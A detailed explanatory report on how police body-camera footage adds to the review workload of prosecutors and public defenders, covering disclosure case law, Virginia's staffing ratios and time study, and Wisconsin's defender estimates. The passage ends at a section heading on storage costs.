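# Police Body-Camera Footage and the Review Backlog in Criminal Cases

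## How police video becomes evidence that someone must watch

A body-worn camera is a small camera on a police officer's uniform that records video and sound. The officer usually switches it on for each encounter with the public. American police forces widely adopted the cameras in the 2010s, after public anger over killings by officers. They hoped that recording encounters would discourage misconduct and settle complaints. Some states now require the cameras. Every officer in Colorado has had to use one since 2023, according to *Mammoth amount of police bodycam footage becoming a headache for prosecutors*, an article in The Journal, a local newspaper.

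Police chiefs saw the cameras mainly as a check on their own officers. Chopard Cohen, in *The Impact of Body-Worn Cameras on a Prosecutor*, warned that the cameras were also "creating evidence in every potential criminal case", and that prosecutors, who have no control over police budgets, would have to review whatever the police sent them. The same video then goes to the accused person's lawyer in discovery, the stage when the prosecution gives its evidence to the defence.

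### The path of a recording

Officers start their body cameras when department policy requires it, and on average they record two to three hours of an eight-hour shift, according to Hamann's guide for prosecutors, *Police Body-Worn Cameras*. Many cameras also keep a short rolling buffer, so the saved file begins 30 seconds to two minutes before the officer pressed the button, usually without sound. In Durango, a small city in south-western Colorado, the buffer is 30 seconds, and the district attorney, Sean Murray, told The Journal that people watching the video in court often hear nothing at first. Officers also start cameras by accident or forget to stop them before going to the bathroom.

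At the end of the shift, the officer puts the camera in a docking station, which charges it and, in the better systems, copies the files to a server or to an evidence-management system, where police upload, label and share video online. Durango uses Evidence.com, from the camera maker Axon. A two-hour recording takes up about four gigabytes. In most systems the officer cannot delete the recording. The software logs who opens or copies each file, and some cameras attach a hash value, a number calculated from the file's contents. If anyone alters the video, the hash value no longer matches.

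The officer, or a colleague at the station, then tags the file with a category and a case. Some newer systems do part of this automatically by attaching the dispatcher's incident number, which also links the video to any dashboard footage. Hamann points out that a search can find only what the tags allow. A video with the wrong number may never reach the right case file, and the lawyers on that case would have no reason to know it exists.

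Prosecutors get video in different ways from county to county. One prosecutor's office usually deals with several police departments, which may use different cameras and store their files in different places. In La Plata County, which includes Durango, prosecutors click through a series of download links, wait for large files to arrive and sort them by hand, while staff answer questions about whether everything has come through. The sheriff's office there has about 56 terabytes on a server that its evidence director calls "essentially full". The office plans to move to a cloud system with a single page for each case.

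Before the video goes any further, someone may have to redact it by blurring, muting or cutting protected details. The *Workgroup Study of the Impact of Body Worn Cameras on Workload* (2018), from the Virginia Compensation Board, the state agency that funds local prosecutors, lists details ranging from medical information and the faces of victims and children to the commands police use with their dogs. The workgroup also collected estimates that redaction takes one and a half to four times the length of the video, so an hour of footage can take half a working day. In *KUSA v. Miller* (2025), a Colorado case over what the city of Aurora had to release to the public, redaction shortened one officer's video from 21 minutes and 35 seconds to 6 minutes and 27 seconds. Public release has its own rules, and a defence lawyer would normally expect to see much more of the video.

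Colorado's prosecutors generally have 21 days to hand over discovery, and New York sets its own deadlines. The defence then has to download everything again. Justin Bogan, who heads the public defender's office in Durango, called the wait "a delay – sometimes one with very important consequences". After the case, the video stays in storage until its retention period ends. State law and department policy set that period, and they commonly base it on the video's label, keeping footage of a felony longer than footage of a routine stop. Durango's police have accumulated 88 terabytes of video since 2018.

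### One stop, four hours of video

A single incident can produce hours of video because every officer present records. Commander Nick Stasi of the Durango police gave The Journal the example of a drink-driving stop that lasts 45 minutes. The prosecutor receives about four hours of video from the arresting officer, every backup officer, and the dashboard camera in each car. Three officers with a body camera and a car camera each would make six recordings, or four and a half hours if all of them stayed from start to finish. Backup usually arrives after the stop has begun, so the total would usually be somewhat lower.

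Those hours of video overlap but are not identical. One officer may be talking to the driver while another questions a passenger out of earshot, and a lawyer cannot tell which recording matters without watching both. Virginia Beach's chief prosecutor told the Virginia workgroup that before body cameras, the police account of such a case was often a one-page report.

Serious cases produce even more recordings. A mid-grade felony such as an aggravated burglary used to come with three or four audio and video recordings and now comes with 50 to 60, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Way too much body camera footage*, though that count includes digital sources other than police cameras. A serious crime produces more than 50 hours of body-camera footage alone, according to the state's district attorneys' council, cited in CBS News Colorado's *Massive volume of digital evidence is crippling Colorado's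 criminal justice system*. Murray, the Durango prosecutor, said his district has fewer criminal cases than it had a couple of decades ago, but lawyers spend dramatically more time on each one.

### Who watches, and what they look for

Prosecutors watch the footage to decide whether to charge someone and with what, to find the moments they will show a jury, and to find anything that helps the accused, which they may have to disclose. Defence lawyers also look for anything that helps the accused, and they check whether the officers' written account matches the footage, whether a search or an arrest was lawful, and whether the client would do better to plead guilty. Some systems let a prosecutor see whether the defence has opened a file. Hamann warns prosecutors not to exploit this, since the clips the defence replays reveal what it is planning.

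The police are the third group. Detectives use the video to work out what happened, and supervisors use it to check on officers and answer complaints. Stasi described a woman who said an officer had touched her inappropriately during a search. The department watched the footage, which covered every angle, and concluded that this had not happened. The department has also used footage to discipline officers. Supervisors usually watch footage for reasons like these, and no court deadline forces them to watch the rest.

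### What the law requires of the lawyers

The prosecutor's duty to disclose favourable evidence starts with a Maryland murder case. John Brady and a companion were sentenced to death in separate trials. Brady admitted taking part but said the companion had done the killing. Prosecutors had a statement in which the companion admitted the killing, but they did not tell Brady's lawyer. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Supreme Court held that suppressing evidence favourable to the accused violates due process where the evidence is "material either to guilt or to punishment", whether or not the prosecutor acted in good faith (quoted in FindLaw's *Brady v. Maryland Case Summary*). Brady won a new hearing on his sentence but not on his guilt. Lawyers call evidence exculpatory if it points to innocence, reduces the offence or the sentence, or undermines a witness. It is material if there is a reasonable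 probability that disclosing it would have changed the result.

The police often hold such evidence without passing it on. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), another death penalty case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the individual prosecutor has a duty to learn of favourable evidence known to others acting for the government, "including the police". A prosecutor therefore cannot excuse a missing video by saying that it never left the police server.

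*Kyles* is harder to apply to a recording that nobody has watched. The officers know what they saw, but they may not know what the camera recorded behind a suspect's back, and it is debatable whether the police "know" the contents of a file just because they store it. Judge Robert Humphreys of the Virginia Court of Appeals and James McCauley, ethics counsel to the Virginia State Bar, advised the state's workgroup that a prosecutor must examine all footage connected with any case the office prosecutes. Lower-paid staff could log and redact the files but could not examine them in the prosecutor's place. Some members asked whether a prosecutor might skip the video when the defendant was about to plead guilty. The workgroup thought this rarely practical, because defence lawyers tend to announce a plea shortly before trial and should do so only after reviewing the evidence themselves. McCauley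 concluded that offices must hire more lawyers or turn cases away, and the ratio of lawyers to cameras became the subject of a long argument in Virginia. His and the judge's views were advice to a study group, and no court had ruled on the point in those terms.

The American Bar Association's model professional conduct rule for prosecutors, rule 3.8(d), which states adopt in their own versions, is broader than *Brady* because it covers anything that tends to negate guilt or mitigate the offence, however slight its likely effect on a verdict. It is also narrower, because it covers only what the prosecutor actually knows. The association's *Prosecutor’s Duty to Disclose Evidence and Information Favorable to the Defense* (2009), a formal ethics opinion, concludes that rule 3.8 does not require a prosecutor to review voluminous files unless it is obvious that they contain something favourable.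 A footnote adds that the separate duties of competence and diligence may require a search anyway. Tennessee's Supreme Court, however, has read its own version of the rule as no broader than *Brady*.

Defence lawyers' duty to review footage comes from a different source, the client's constitutional right to effective counsel. In *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a defence lawyer must investigate reasonably or make a reasonable decision that a particular investigation is unnecessary. To overturn a conviction, the client has to show that the lawyer's work fell below that standard and that there is a reasonable probability that better work would have changed the outcome. A lawyer may therefore leave some footage unwatched for a good reason, but often has to know what is in a video to have a good reason for skipping it.

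### Handing over an archive nobody has searched

A prosecutor short of time might give the defence every file without searching any. The dispute over whether this satisfies *Brady* began with documents in fraud cases much larger than a traffic-stop case.

Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of the energy company Enron, argued that the government had buried helpful evidence in an open file of several hundred million pages. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit rejected this argument in *United States v. Skilling* (2009), holding that, as a general rule, the government need not point the defence to exculpatory evidence within a larger mass of disclosed material. It also relied on the fact that prosecutors had made the file electronic and searchable, supplied indexes, and picked out the documents they thought important to either side. The court added that padding a file with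 superfluous material, making it unduly onerous to access, or hiding a known exculpatory item in it could each raise a *Brady* problem.

A year later, the Sixth Circuit followed that reasoning in *United States v. Warshak* (2010). The government had turned over some 17 million pages copied from a company's computers and admitted that it had not reviewed all of them. The court answered that not knowing whether a document is relevant is different from including irrelevant ones on purpose. It was also unpersuaded by the defence lawyers' sworn statement that they could not meet their constitutional obligation to review all the evidence, noting that they had cited no authority for such an obligation. Several courts have since taken the same approach. A magistrate judge in *United States v. Salyer* instead ordered prosecutors to search the material they had already disclosed and identify anything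 exculpatory in it, but that order binds no other court.

Police video fits these precedents badly. In *Warshak* the files came from the defendants' own company, and a defence expert testified that he could search them quickly by keyword. Body-camera footage comes from the police and can't be searched by keyword until it has been transcribed, and even then the transcript will miss a hand going into a pocket. In *Skilling* the Fifth Circuit also thought the government no better placed than the defendant to find helpful material, whereas a prosecutor with a body-camera case can ask the officer who wore the camera. However, fifty hours of video takes only a little over a week to watch, and judges who accepted several hundred million pages are unlikely to call that unduly onerous. The defence lawyer's main difficulty is having many such cases at once, and *Skilling* and *Warshak* offer little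 help with that because each concerned one defendant's file.

Redaction also complicates the shortcut. An office has to watch footage before it can blur faces or cut scenes, and *Brady* applies to whatever it cuts because the office has withheld that footage.

### Recorded, received and viewed hours

This work can be measured in three ways. Recorded hours are what the cameras captured, received hours are what reached a lawyer's office, and viewed hours are what a person watched. Most published figures give only one of these, and many do not make clear which.

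Durango's 88 terabytes is the amount of video the police have recorded and kept, not the amount any lawyer received. At Hamann's rate of two gigabytes an hour, it would come to roughly 44,000 hours, though file sizes vary with the camera. Consultants in Baltimore County, Maryland, came closer to measuring what lawyers have to review. In the first half of 2018, there were 18,678 hours of video for the types of crime they studied, of which 6,701 hours belonged to incidents that became cases for the prosecutor. Assuming that lawyers had to watch all 18,678 hours would nearly triple the estimated cost of review.

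Hours viewed, by contrast, can understate how much footage needs watching. Prosecutors in Henrico County, Virginia, logged their viewing from 2016 and averaged about 2,000 hours a year. Their log was one of the few such records the Virginia Compensation Board could find. But the office asked the police only for the footage it needed for particular cases, and nobody had totalled what the police held. The county's chief prosecutor, Shannon Taylor, told the workgroup that her staff could only triage, watching first what defence lawyers had asked for. The 2,000 hours therefore measure how much her office had time to watch, which may be well short of what its cases required.

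## Virginia: how many prosecutors does a camera program need?

In Virginia, cities and counties decide whether their police wear cameras, but the state pays for most of the prosecutors who have to deal with the footage. Virginia has 120 elected chief prosecutors, called Commonwealth's attorneys. Most of them told the Virginia Compensation Board's 2018 workgroup that their local governments had either not consulted them about the cameras or only informed them of the plan.

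The Board distributes state money for prosecutors by formula. In 2018 the formula counted felony defendants and felony sentencings, so a burglary with ten hours of video brought an office no more staff than one with a short written report. It excluded misdemeanours because state law lets prosecutors choose whether to take them. Nearly every office takes some, often using lawyers paid by the city or county.

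Early in 2018 the prosecutors' association asked the legislature for a fixed ratio of cameras to lawyers hired to handle the footage. The Senate's finance committee put the association's figure, one lawyer for every 50 cameras, into its draft budget and told local governments to pay. A House committee also wanted local governments to pay but set no ratio. Local governments objected, and neither version became law. Legislative staff later calculated that the Senate's ratio would have required 156 new lawyers, at a cost of about $11 million. The legislature asked the Compensation Board to convene the workgroup instead.

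### Seven lawyers for 14,000 hours

The one-to-50 ratio came from Virginia Beach. Colin Stolle, the city's chief prosecutor, estimated that the arrests police made there in 2014 would have produced just over 14,000 hours of video if every officer had worn a camera. A lawyer who works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks works 2,000 hours a year, so watching all the video would take seven full-time lawyers. The workgroup's report equates that with roughly one lawyer for every 50 cameras.

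The 14,000 hours were a projection. In late 2018 the city was still introducing its cameras and had no count of actual footage to check it against. Dividing by 2,000 assumes that a lawyer spends the whole working year watching video, with no time for court, phone calls or training. The ratio of one lawyer to 50 cameras is also imprecise. At that ratio, seven lawyers would cover 350 cameras, but the city expected to have about 425, according to its answer to the workgroup's survey, or 450, according to legislative staff. With seven lawyers, that would be one for every 61 to 64 cameras.

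Elsewhere in the country, people most often quoted one post for every 100 cameras. Susan Hooks, Stolle's deputy, traced that figure to the city prosecutor's office in Phoenix, Arizona, which handles only misdemeanours. Staff there had based it on an estimate of how long it took them to review and process police video. They kept revising the estimate as the police changed their rules on when to record and as the law on redaction changed, and by the time Hooks reached them they were considering something closer to one per 75.

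### Same number of cameras, very different amounts of video

The workgroup also surveyed Virginia's 120 prosecutors' offices, and 114 answered. Police in 84 of their jurisdictions had cameras or were introducing them, 7,486 in all. Only 51 offices could say how many hours of video they had received over 12 months, and many of those gave estimates. Their total was 181,192 hours.

The survey's office-by-office answers allow a rough check on Virginia Beach's projection. The 51 offices that reported hours had about 5,330 cameras in their jurisdictions and received an average of 34 hours of video per camera per year. Virginia Beach's figure of 14,000 hours for 425 cameras comes to 33 hours per camera. Stolle's estimate looks reasonable as an average for the state.

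The average is a poor guide to any one office, though. Newport News received 42,127 hours from 412 cameras, about 102 hours each. Norfolk, a few miles away, reported 499 hours from 600 cameras, less than an hour each. Fredericksburg's figure was 137 hours per camera and Fairfax County's was just under one. Norfolk's officers must have recorded far more than 499 hours, because 600 officers recording two to three hours a shift would pass that total in a single day. The offices must have differed in how much video they asked for, or in how they counted it.

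A fixed ratio of lawyers to cameras would not account for differences in hours. At one lawyer per 50 cameras, Norfolk would have gained 12 lawyers for its 499 hours and Newport News eight or nine for its 42,127.

### Who has to watch, and who has to pay

Local governments questioned the prosecutors' proposal. They disliked the idea of one formula for every place, and they asked how much footage anyone really had to view, whether police staff or paralegals could view it for less money, and why local governments should pay. The state had not funded any new prosecutor posts for growth in felony cases since the 2008 budget year, and by its own staffing formula it was 102 lawyers and 57 support staff short. Cities and counties were already paying for staff to fill part of that gap.

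The workgroup accepted its legal advisers' view that prosecutors must watch the footage themselves rather than leave it to cheaper staff. One adviser, the state bar's James McCauley, based his written opinion on the constitutional duty to find and disclose evidence favourable to the defence, and on the professional rules that require every lawyer, including prosecutors, to be competent and diligent. An overwhelming workload is no defence to a complaint under those rules. He cited an earlier Virginia ethics opinion that a chief prosecutor breaks the rules if the office carries impossible caseloads, as does a supervisor who assigns them.

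The bar's rule on exculpatory evidence does not require prosecutors to look for it, so McCauley's argument for watching all the footage rests on the Supreme Court's decisions and the general duty to prepare properly. Neither sets a number of hours, and a court might accept partial viewing in a minor case. The workgroup did not pursue that possibility. Its members accepted that a lawyer must watch everything, which let them calculate the number of lawyers needed directly from the hours of video received, as Stolle had done.

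McCauley's alternative to hiring was for prosecutors to decline cases. Prosecutors in Chesterfield County had recently done something similar. For about five months in 2018, they stopped handling some or all misdemeanours in the lower court. Court staff had to deal with requests for postponements, discovery motions and calls from victims, extra work that Tricia Muller, a court administrator there, described as "literally jaw-dropping". She thought a permanent withdrawal would cripple the district courts. The state police warned that troopers did not know enough law to stand in for a prosecutor and would need at least four more hours of training.

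The local officials and the prosecutors eventually met separately and reached a compromise. Each city or county would negotiate staffing with its own prosecutor. If they could not agree, the local government would have to fund one entry-level lawyer for every 75 cameras, counting any posts it had already created for camera work. In return, both sides wanted the state to fill its own shortfall, at a cost of about $8 million a year.

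The workgroup published no calculation behind the number 75, which is halfway between Virginia Beach's figure and Phoenix's and close to the one Phoenix was considering. At the 34 hours per camera in the workgroup's own survey, 75 cameras send a prosecutor's office about 2,550 hours of video a year. That is more than a full-time lawyer works, so the ratio would not have funded enough lawyers to watch everything. It is better understood as a negotiated figure than a measurement, and the workgroup said it lacked the data for a permanent standard.

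The bargain also didn't cover every police agency. Small towns and universities with their own police could buy cameras and send the footage to the county's prosecutor, but had no authority to pay for the prosecutor's staff. The state police were testing five cameras, and a statewide rollout would have added work in every prosecutor's office with no local government to bill for it.

### Two attempts to count the work

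The best Virginia data came from the viewing log in Henrico County, next to Richmond. In an average year, Shannon Taylor's staff watched 2,006 hours of footage from 2,191 cases, or about 55 minutes a case. They spent slightly more of that time on misdemeanours than on felonies, because there were more misdemeanour cases. Only around 15 cases a year had more than five hours of footage, and they made up about 6 per cent of the viewing. The longest had 21 hours.

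Henrico's police had 422 cameras. Applied to Taylor's 2,006 hours, Stolle's method would give the county one lawyer for all 422, while the compromise ratio gives five or six. But those hours don't measure the whole job. Taylor's staff mainly watched footage that defence lawyers had asked for, and they got through little more than half of the 3,516 hours that the office told the survey it had received in a year. In the same years the county's courts recorded about 22,000 misdemeanour filings a year, while the office viewed footage in 1,333 misdemeanour cases. The true gap is still wide, though smaller than these figures suggest, because Virginia's courts count every charge separately and many of those charges never reach a prosecutor.

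The workgroup thought more highly of the study from Baltimore County, which surrounds the city of Baltimore but has its own prosecutor. Consultants from the Justice Management Institute based the study on police and prosecution records. In the first half of 2018, the county's police made 115,102 videos of 32,528 incidents. The videos totaled 18,678 hours, of which 6,701 came from cases the office prosecuted. The county had already funded 11 posts for camera work, and the consultants recommended six more, though they thought a simpler redaction process might reduce the number.

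Baltimore County's figures suggest that Virginia Beach underestimated the time needed for each hour of video. The prosecuted cases would produce about 13,400 hours of video a year, close to Stolle's 14,000. Seventeen posts would handle roughly 790 hours each, well under half of his 2,000. The comparison is imperfect because the 17 were staff posts in general and their work included redaction. Even so, people who handle police video for a living evidently process much less than one hour of footage per hour of work.

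The workgroup wanted a similar study for Virginia, but prosecutors and police there did not keep records consistently enough. It recommended that offices report their footage every quarter and that the workgroup continue for two more years.

### The ratio in practice

The legislature wrote the compromise into the 2019 budget, including the right of a local government and its prosecutor to agree on a different arrangement. That autumn, an enlarged workgroup reviewed how the compromise was working and reported the results in the Virginia Secretary of Public Safety and Homeland Security's *Workgroup Study of the Workload Impact of Body Worn Cameras* (2019). By then, police in 87 prosecutors' jurisdictions had about 8,782 cameras, and local governments were paying about $6.5 million a year for 64 full-time lawyers and 27 full-time support staff to deal with the footage.

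A ratio of one lawyer per 75 cameras would require at least 117 lawyers for that many cameras. The offices actually had about one full-time lawyer per 137 cameras, and only 21 of the 87 met the ratio. Most of those 21 served places with fewer than 100,000 people, where one extra lawyer can be enough. The other offices may still have been following the rule, which let prosecutors accept less. Eighteen of them had agreed to receive no extra money.

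The ratio also left out defence lawyers. David Johnson, who ran Virginia's public defence agency, told the group about a survey of almost 500 of them. In the survey, 93 per cent of the public defenders had trouble finding time to review all the footage, and more than a third of the private lawyers who take court-appointed cases were considering taking fewer or none.

Only 37 offices sent in footage data for the first quarter of reporting, and only 20 broke it down by type of case. Those 20 had received an average of 1.92 hours of body-camera video per felony case and 0.93 hours per misdemeanour. The group asked the legislature to continue the study and to keep the ratio until July 2021.

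### Thirteen weeks of logged time

In 2021 the legislature paid for a different kind of measurement, a time study, in which staff log their working time by type of task. The Virginia Compensation Board hired the National Center for State Courts, a non-profit research organisation, to conduct it. The findings appear in the Board's *Comprehensive Review and Time Study of Assistant Commonwealth’s Attorney Workload* (2023). The study covered all of the prosecutors' work and was meant mainly to replace the old formula, but the steering committee, which included Stolle and Taylor, asked the researchers to track video separately.

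From 28 February to 29 May 2022, every prosecutor in the state had to record all working time, including evenings and weekends, by type of case and type of task. Ninety-five per cent took part, and on an average weekday 89 per cent of them made entries. Prosecutors logged body-camera video separately from dashboard video and from other recordings, such as doorbell cameras and jail phone calls. The researchers scaled the 13 weeks up to a year and divided the time spent on each type of case by the number of cases filed. They call the result, an average number of minutes per case, a case weight.

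The table shows the results for some common types of case. The footage columns count only time when watching was the lawyer's main activity.

| Type of case | All lawyer time (minutes) | All footage (minutes) | Body-camera footage only (minutes) | Footage as share of lawyer time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult murder and manslaughter | 11,373 | 618 | 292 | 5% |
| Adult felony domestic violence | 2,641 | 212 | 149 | 8% |
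| Adult felony drink-driving | 1,201 | 136 | 88 | 11% |
| Adult felony drug possession | 464 | 34 | 31 | 7% |
| Adult felony property crime | 552 | 25 | 19 | 5% |
| Adult misdemeanour drink-driving | 275 | 48 | 38 | 17% |
| Adult misdemeanour domestic violence | 366 | 29 | 26 | 8% |
| Other adult misdemeanours | 147 | 10 | 9 | 7% |
| Juvenile misdemeanour domestic violence | 485 | 105 | 102 | 22% |

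Murder cases take by far the most viewing time, but video is a small share of the total because lawyers spend so long on everything else. Video takes up the largest share of time in cases where an officer deals with people at length and there is little else in the file. A prosecutor spends about four and a half hours on an ordinary misdemeanour drink-driving case, including 48 minutes on video.

These averages probably understate the work in places with cameras. Not every Virginia police force had cameras in 2022, and court records do not show which cases came from forces that did, so the researchers had to average cases from both groups together.

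Prosecutors also told the researchers that they often run video in the background while drafting a motion or doing other work. They recorded this time separately in the study, and it came to 4.33 per cent of all working time, or about an hour and three-quarters in a 40-hour week. Across the state's 1,026 prosecutors, that equals the full working time of about 44 people. Most of the video was body-camera footage. The researchers left these hours out of the case weights because they had already counted them under the other work. The time study cannot show how much a lawyer takes in from video played this way. If lawyers gave the footage their full attention, they would need extra time to watch it.

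### Dividing by a real working year

The study also gives a better figure for a lawyer's working year than Virginia Beach's 2,000 hours. The researchers started with 365 days and subtracted weekends, 13 public holidays, 15 days of vacation, 15 of sick leave and five of training, which left 213. From each eight-hour day they subtracted 75 minutes for work not tied to a particular case, such as supervision and administration. That leaves an assistant prosecutor 405 minutes a day for casework, or 86,265 minutes (just under 1,438 hours) a year.

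Dividing Stolle's 14,000 hours by this figure gives 9.7 lawyers, compared with his seven. For 425 cameras, that is one lawyer for every 44, which is more lawyers per camera than the ratio the local governments had rejected. The calculation still assumes that the lawyers watch at normal speed, take no notes and leave the redaction to somebody else. The 9.7 represents the lawyer time that watching all the footage would add, spread across everyone who handles cases with video, so the city would not need ten people who only watch footage.

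### Time spent and time needed

A time study records the time lawyers spend, so a file that a prosecutor never opens counts as zero minutes, whether the file was irrelevant or the prosecutor had a trial the next morning. An office without enough staff to watch its footage will therefore report low viewing times, and a formula based on those times would continue to give it too few lawyers. The National Center said that its own figures "do not necessarily indicate how much time attorneys should spend".

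A rough comparison of the minutes lawyers logged in 2022 with the 2019 reports gives some idea of how much video goes unwatched. The 20 offices that reported in 2019 had received about 115 minutes of body-camera video per felony case. In 2022, adult felony prosecutors watched more than that on average only in murder and domestic violence cases. They watched 31 minutes in drug possession cases and 19 in property crime cases. For misdemeanours, the offices had received about 56 minutes per case, and lawyers watched 38 in drink-driving cases and nine in the large miscellaneous group. Offices that could report their footage in 2019 may have been the ones with the most of it, and the 2022 averages leave out background viewing and include police forces without cameras. These problems could explain part of the difference, but probably not a gap as wide as 56 minutes against nine.

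The researchers tried to correct for this in two ways. In August 2022 they asked all prosecutors whether they had enough time for each of their tasks, and 527, just over half, answered. In adult felony cases, 36 per cent said they almost never or seldom had enough time to review body-camera footage, compared with 46 per cent in misdemeanour cases. Prosecutors who felt overworked may have been more likely to answer, but they could equally have been too busy to.

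Panels of experienced prosecutors then reviewed the case weights and added time where they thought good work required it. They had to state what share of cases needed the extra work, how long it would take and why, and to keep revising until they agreed. For misdemeanour drink-driving, the panel decided 95 per cent of cases needed another two hours to review body-camera and dashboard video, which would raise the average footage review time by 114 minutes, from 48 to 162. The felony panel added 90 minutes of video review to the average felony drink-driving case, and the misdemeanour panel added an hour to every domestic violence case.

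These additions are the closest Virginia has come to an official estimate of how much viewing its cases need. They are also prosecutors' opinions about how many prosecutors the state should have, and a committee made up largely of Commonwealth's attorneys approved them. The panels do not seem to have raised every number they could, since they left the figure for ordinary misdemeanours almost unchanged and added only six minutes for a second viewing in murder cases.

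The study found that prosecuting every adult misdemeanour drink-driving case in Virginia would take 83.6 full-time lawyers. The additional video accounts for more than a quarter of the new weight for those cases, or about 23 of those lawyers.

The Compensation Board adopted the new weights in June 2023. Under them, prosecutors' offices qualified for 863 state-funded lawyers, but the state was paying for 729. Funding the other 134 would cost $10.84 million a year. The formula does not include the number of cameras and accounts for video only through the minutes that lawyers logged and the panels added. It also still covers only felonies. Prosecuting every misdemeanour would take another 392 lawyers, whom the state does not fund, so the cases in which video takes up the largest share of a prosecutor's time remain the responsibility of the cities and counties that bought the cameras. Under the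 new weights, Virginia Beach would need 34 lawyers for felonies and 22 for misdemeanours, compared with the 44 it had.

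## Wisconsin: what the footage costs public defenders

Virginia's time study covered only prosecutors, although the defence receives much the same video. Wisconsin's Office of the State Public Defender, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, has tried to count the defence's work. In 2021 it had 36 local trial offices and posts for 372 lawyers. It also paid private lawyers to take the cases its own staff could not, about 39 per cent of new cases in 2019–20.

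The public defender agency's figures appear in the Legislative Fiscal Bureau's *Video Evidence Server Storage and Workload Staffing (Public Defender)* (2021), a briefing by the legislature's budget staff for its finance committee. Video became common in the defenders' files after a 2005 law required police to record interrogations of juveniles and encouraged them to record those of adults suspected of felonies. Body-camera footage followed from 2015. In a 2020 state survey, 88 per cent of the police agencies that replied used body or dashboard cameras.

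### Nine months of video in Milwaukee

From 1 December 2019 to 31 August 2020, staff at the agency's Milwaukee trial office kept count of the video they received.

| | Misdemeanours | Felonies | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with video | 448 | 597 | 1,045 |
| Videos | 4,247 | 8,722 | 12,969 |
| Hours of video | 1,391 | 2,611 | 4,002 |
| Average videos per case | 9 | 15 | 12 |
| Average hours per case | 3.11 | 4.37 | 3.83 |

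A typical video ran for less than 20 minutes, and videos in felony cases were slightly shorter than in misdemeanour cases. Felony cases take longer to review because they have more recordings.

The count covers hours of video received and does not show how much of it anyone watched. It also leaves out cases that came without video, so it cannot show what share of the office's work involved video. More than half of the period fell after 22 March 2020, when the state's Supreme Court suspended most in-person hearings, and more video may have arrived later in cases that the pandemic had stalled. Milwaukee is the state's largest city, and its police can probably send more officers, and so more cameras, to an incident than a small-town force can.

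### From one office to 91 posts

From the Milwaukee count, the agency estimated that downloading and watching the video in its cases would require 90.8 full-time posts, about a quarter as many as it had for lawyers. The agency assumed that half of its cases involved body-camera footage, according to Urban Milwaukee's *WI Public Defenders Office Wants 40 More Employees*, and it left out video from squad cars and private cameras. If three-quarters of the cases had body-camera video, the same method would give 136 posts.

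It is also unclear which cases the agency included. It assigned 121,919 new cases in 2019–20, including those sent to private lawyers. If half of them had video, averaging 3.83 hours per case as in Milwaukee, watching it all would take 112 people. The same calculation for the 73,554 trial cases assigned to the agency's own staff gives 68 people. The agency's figure falls between the two, and the Bureau did not publish a calculation.

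According to the Bureau's paper, a trial lawyer with the minimum caseload set by state law may need to review more than 529 hours of video a year, over a quarter of a 2,080-hour working year. The minimum is 184.5 felonies a year, 492 misdemeanours, or a mixture of these and other cases. At 4.37 hours each, 184.5 felonies would bring about 806 hours of video if every case had some, and 403 if half did. For a lawyer who handled only misdemeanours, the totals would be 1,530 and 765 hours. None of these matches 529, but a lawyer with two-thirds of a felony load and a third of a misdemeanour load would receive about 524 hours if half the cases had video.

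A simpler explanation may be that the agency calculated the total first and then divided it among its lawyers. The 90.8 posts represent 188,864 hours of work, and dividing that by 529 gives 357, a little below the agency's 372 lawyer posts. If the agency did this, the two figures are a single estimate, and any cases in it that private lawyers handled would make each staff lawyer's load look heavier than it is.

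Wherever the figure of a quarter comes from, 529 hours is probably a larger share of a defender's working year. The 2,080-hour year, like Virginia Beach's 2,000 hours, makes no allowance for leave or training. If Wisconsin's defenders have about as much time for casework as Virginia's prosecutors, 1,438 hours a year, the video would take up 37 per cent of it.

### Watching it again with the client

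The agency told legislators that a lawyer must watch all the video in a case, which is stricter than the constitutional duty to investigate reasonably. But its estimate looks low in one respect, because reviewing a case takes more than playing the files once.

The lawyer also has to go through the video with the client, who was there and may recognise something the lawyer missed. In April 2020 Wisconsin adopted Marsy's Law, a constitutional amendment that expanded crime victims' rights. One staff lawyer told the agency that since it took effect, orders had allowed clients to watch video only in the lawyer's presence, "doubling or tripling" the time. Watching the video from an average Milwaukee felony alone and then again with the client takes a lawyer almost nine hours, not counting pauses for notes or discussion.

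Prosecutors in Wisconsin send footage on a flash drive or through a link to an evidence-management system, and the link expires after 30 days. Staff lawyers described chasing missing recordings, finding software to play the videos, organising the files and comparing the footage with the written police reports. The Milwaukee staff tracked how long downloads took, but the Bureau's paper does not include the results.

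Paralegals and other staff can do much of the fetching and sorting. The agency was also willing to let them do a preliminary review, which goes further than the legal advice to Virginia's workgroup. Wisconsin's lawyers would still have to watch everything afterwards, so this would save them little viewing time, though it could help them decide where to look closely.

### How much do the lawyers watch?

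The agency surveyed 100 of its staff lawyers about the time they spent watching video. Urban Milwaukee reported that about half spent six to ten hours a week, 18 per cent spent more than ten, and the other third spent one to five. The agency estimated that a typical lawyer would need 529 hours a year, which is just over ten hours a week even with no holidays. Fewer than one in five of the lawyers surveyed reported spending that much time. The pandemic may have reduced their viewing that year, and people are not good at estimating their own hours, but the survey still suggests that the lawyers were leaving a good deal of video unwatched.

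JusticeText, a company that makes review software for defence lawyers, surveyed 109 people in its own pilot programmes. Over two-thirds spent more than ten hours a month reviewing recordings by hand, including interrogations and jail calls as well as police video. The respondents had already agreed to try the company's product, and the company uses their answers to promote it. Even so, ten hours a month is much less than the weekly hours most of the Wisconsin lawyers reported.

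Milwaukee cases with video averaged 187 minutes of footage for a misdemeanour and 262 for a felony. For a rough comparison, prosecutors in Virginia's time study watched an average of 10 minutes in a miscellaneous misdemeanour, 25 in a felony property case and 212 in a felony domestic violence case.

The difference is large in the minor cases, but some of it arises because Milwaukee's averages cover only cases with video, while Virginia's cover all cases, including those from police forces without cameras. The two sets of figures would agree if only about one in 19 of Virginia's miscellaneous misdemeanours and about one in ten of its felony property cases had video. That seems too few for a state where police in most jurisdictions wore cameras by 2019.

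But Milwaukee's average is probably too high for many of the Virginia cases. Wisconsin's defenders generally represent people who could go to jail, whereas Virginia's miscellaneous group includes minor charges that may come with one short recording. The figures are also two years apart, and one covers defenders while the other covers prosecutors. A Virginia prosecutor who played a recording at double speed would have logged half its length, and the averages leave out background viewing. The comparison suggests that prosecutors watch much less footage than defenders receive, but measuring the gap would require recording the hours received and the hours viewed for the same cases.

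### Paying to store it

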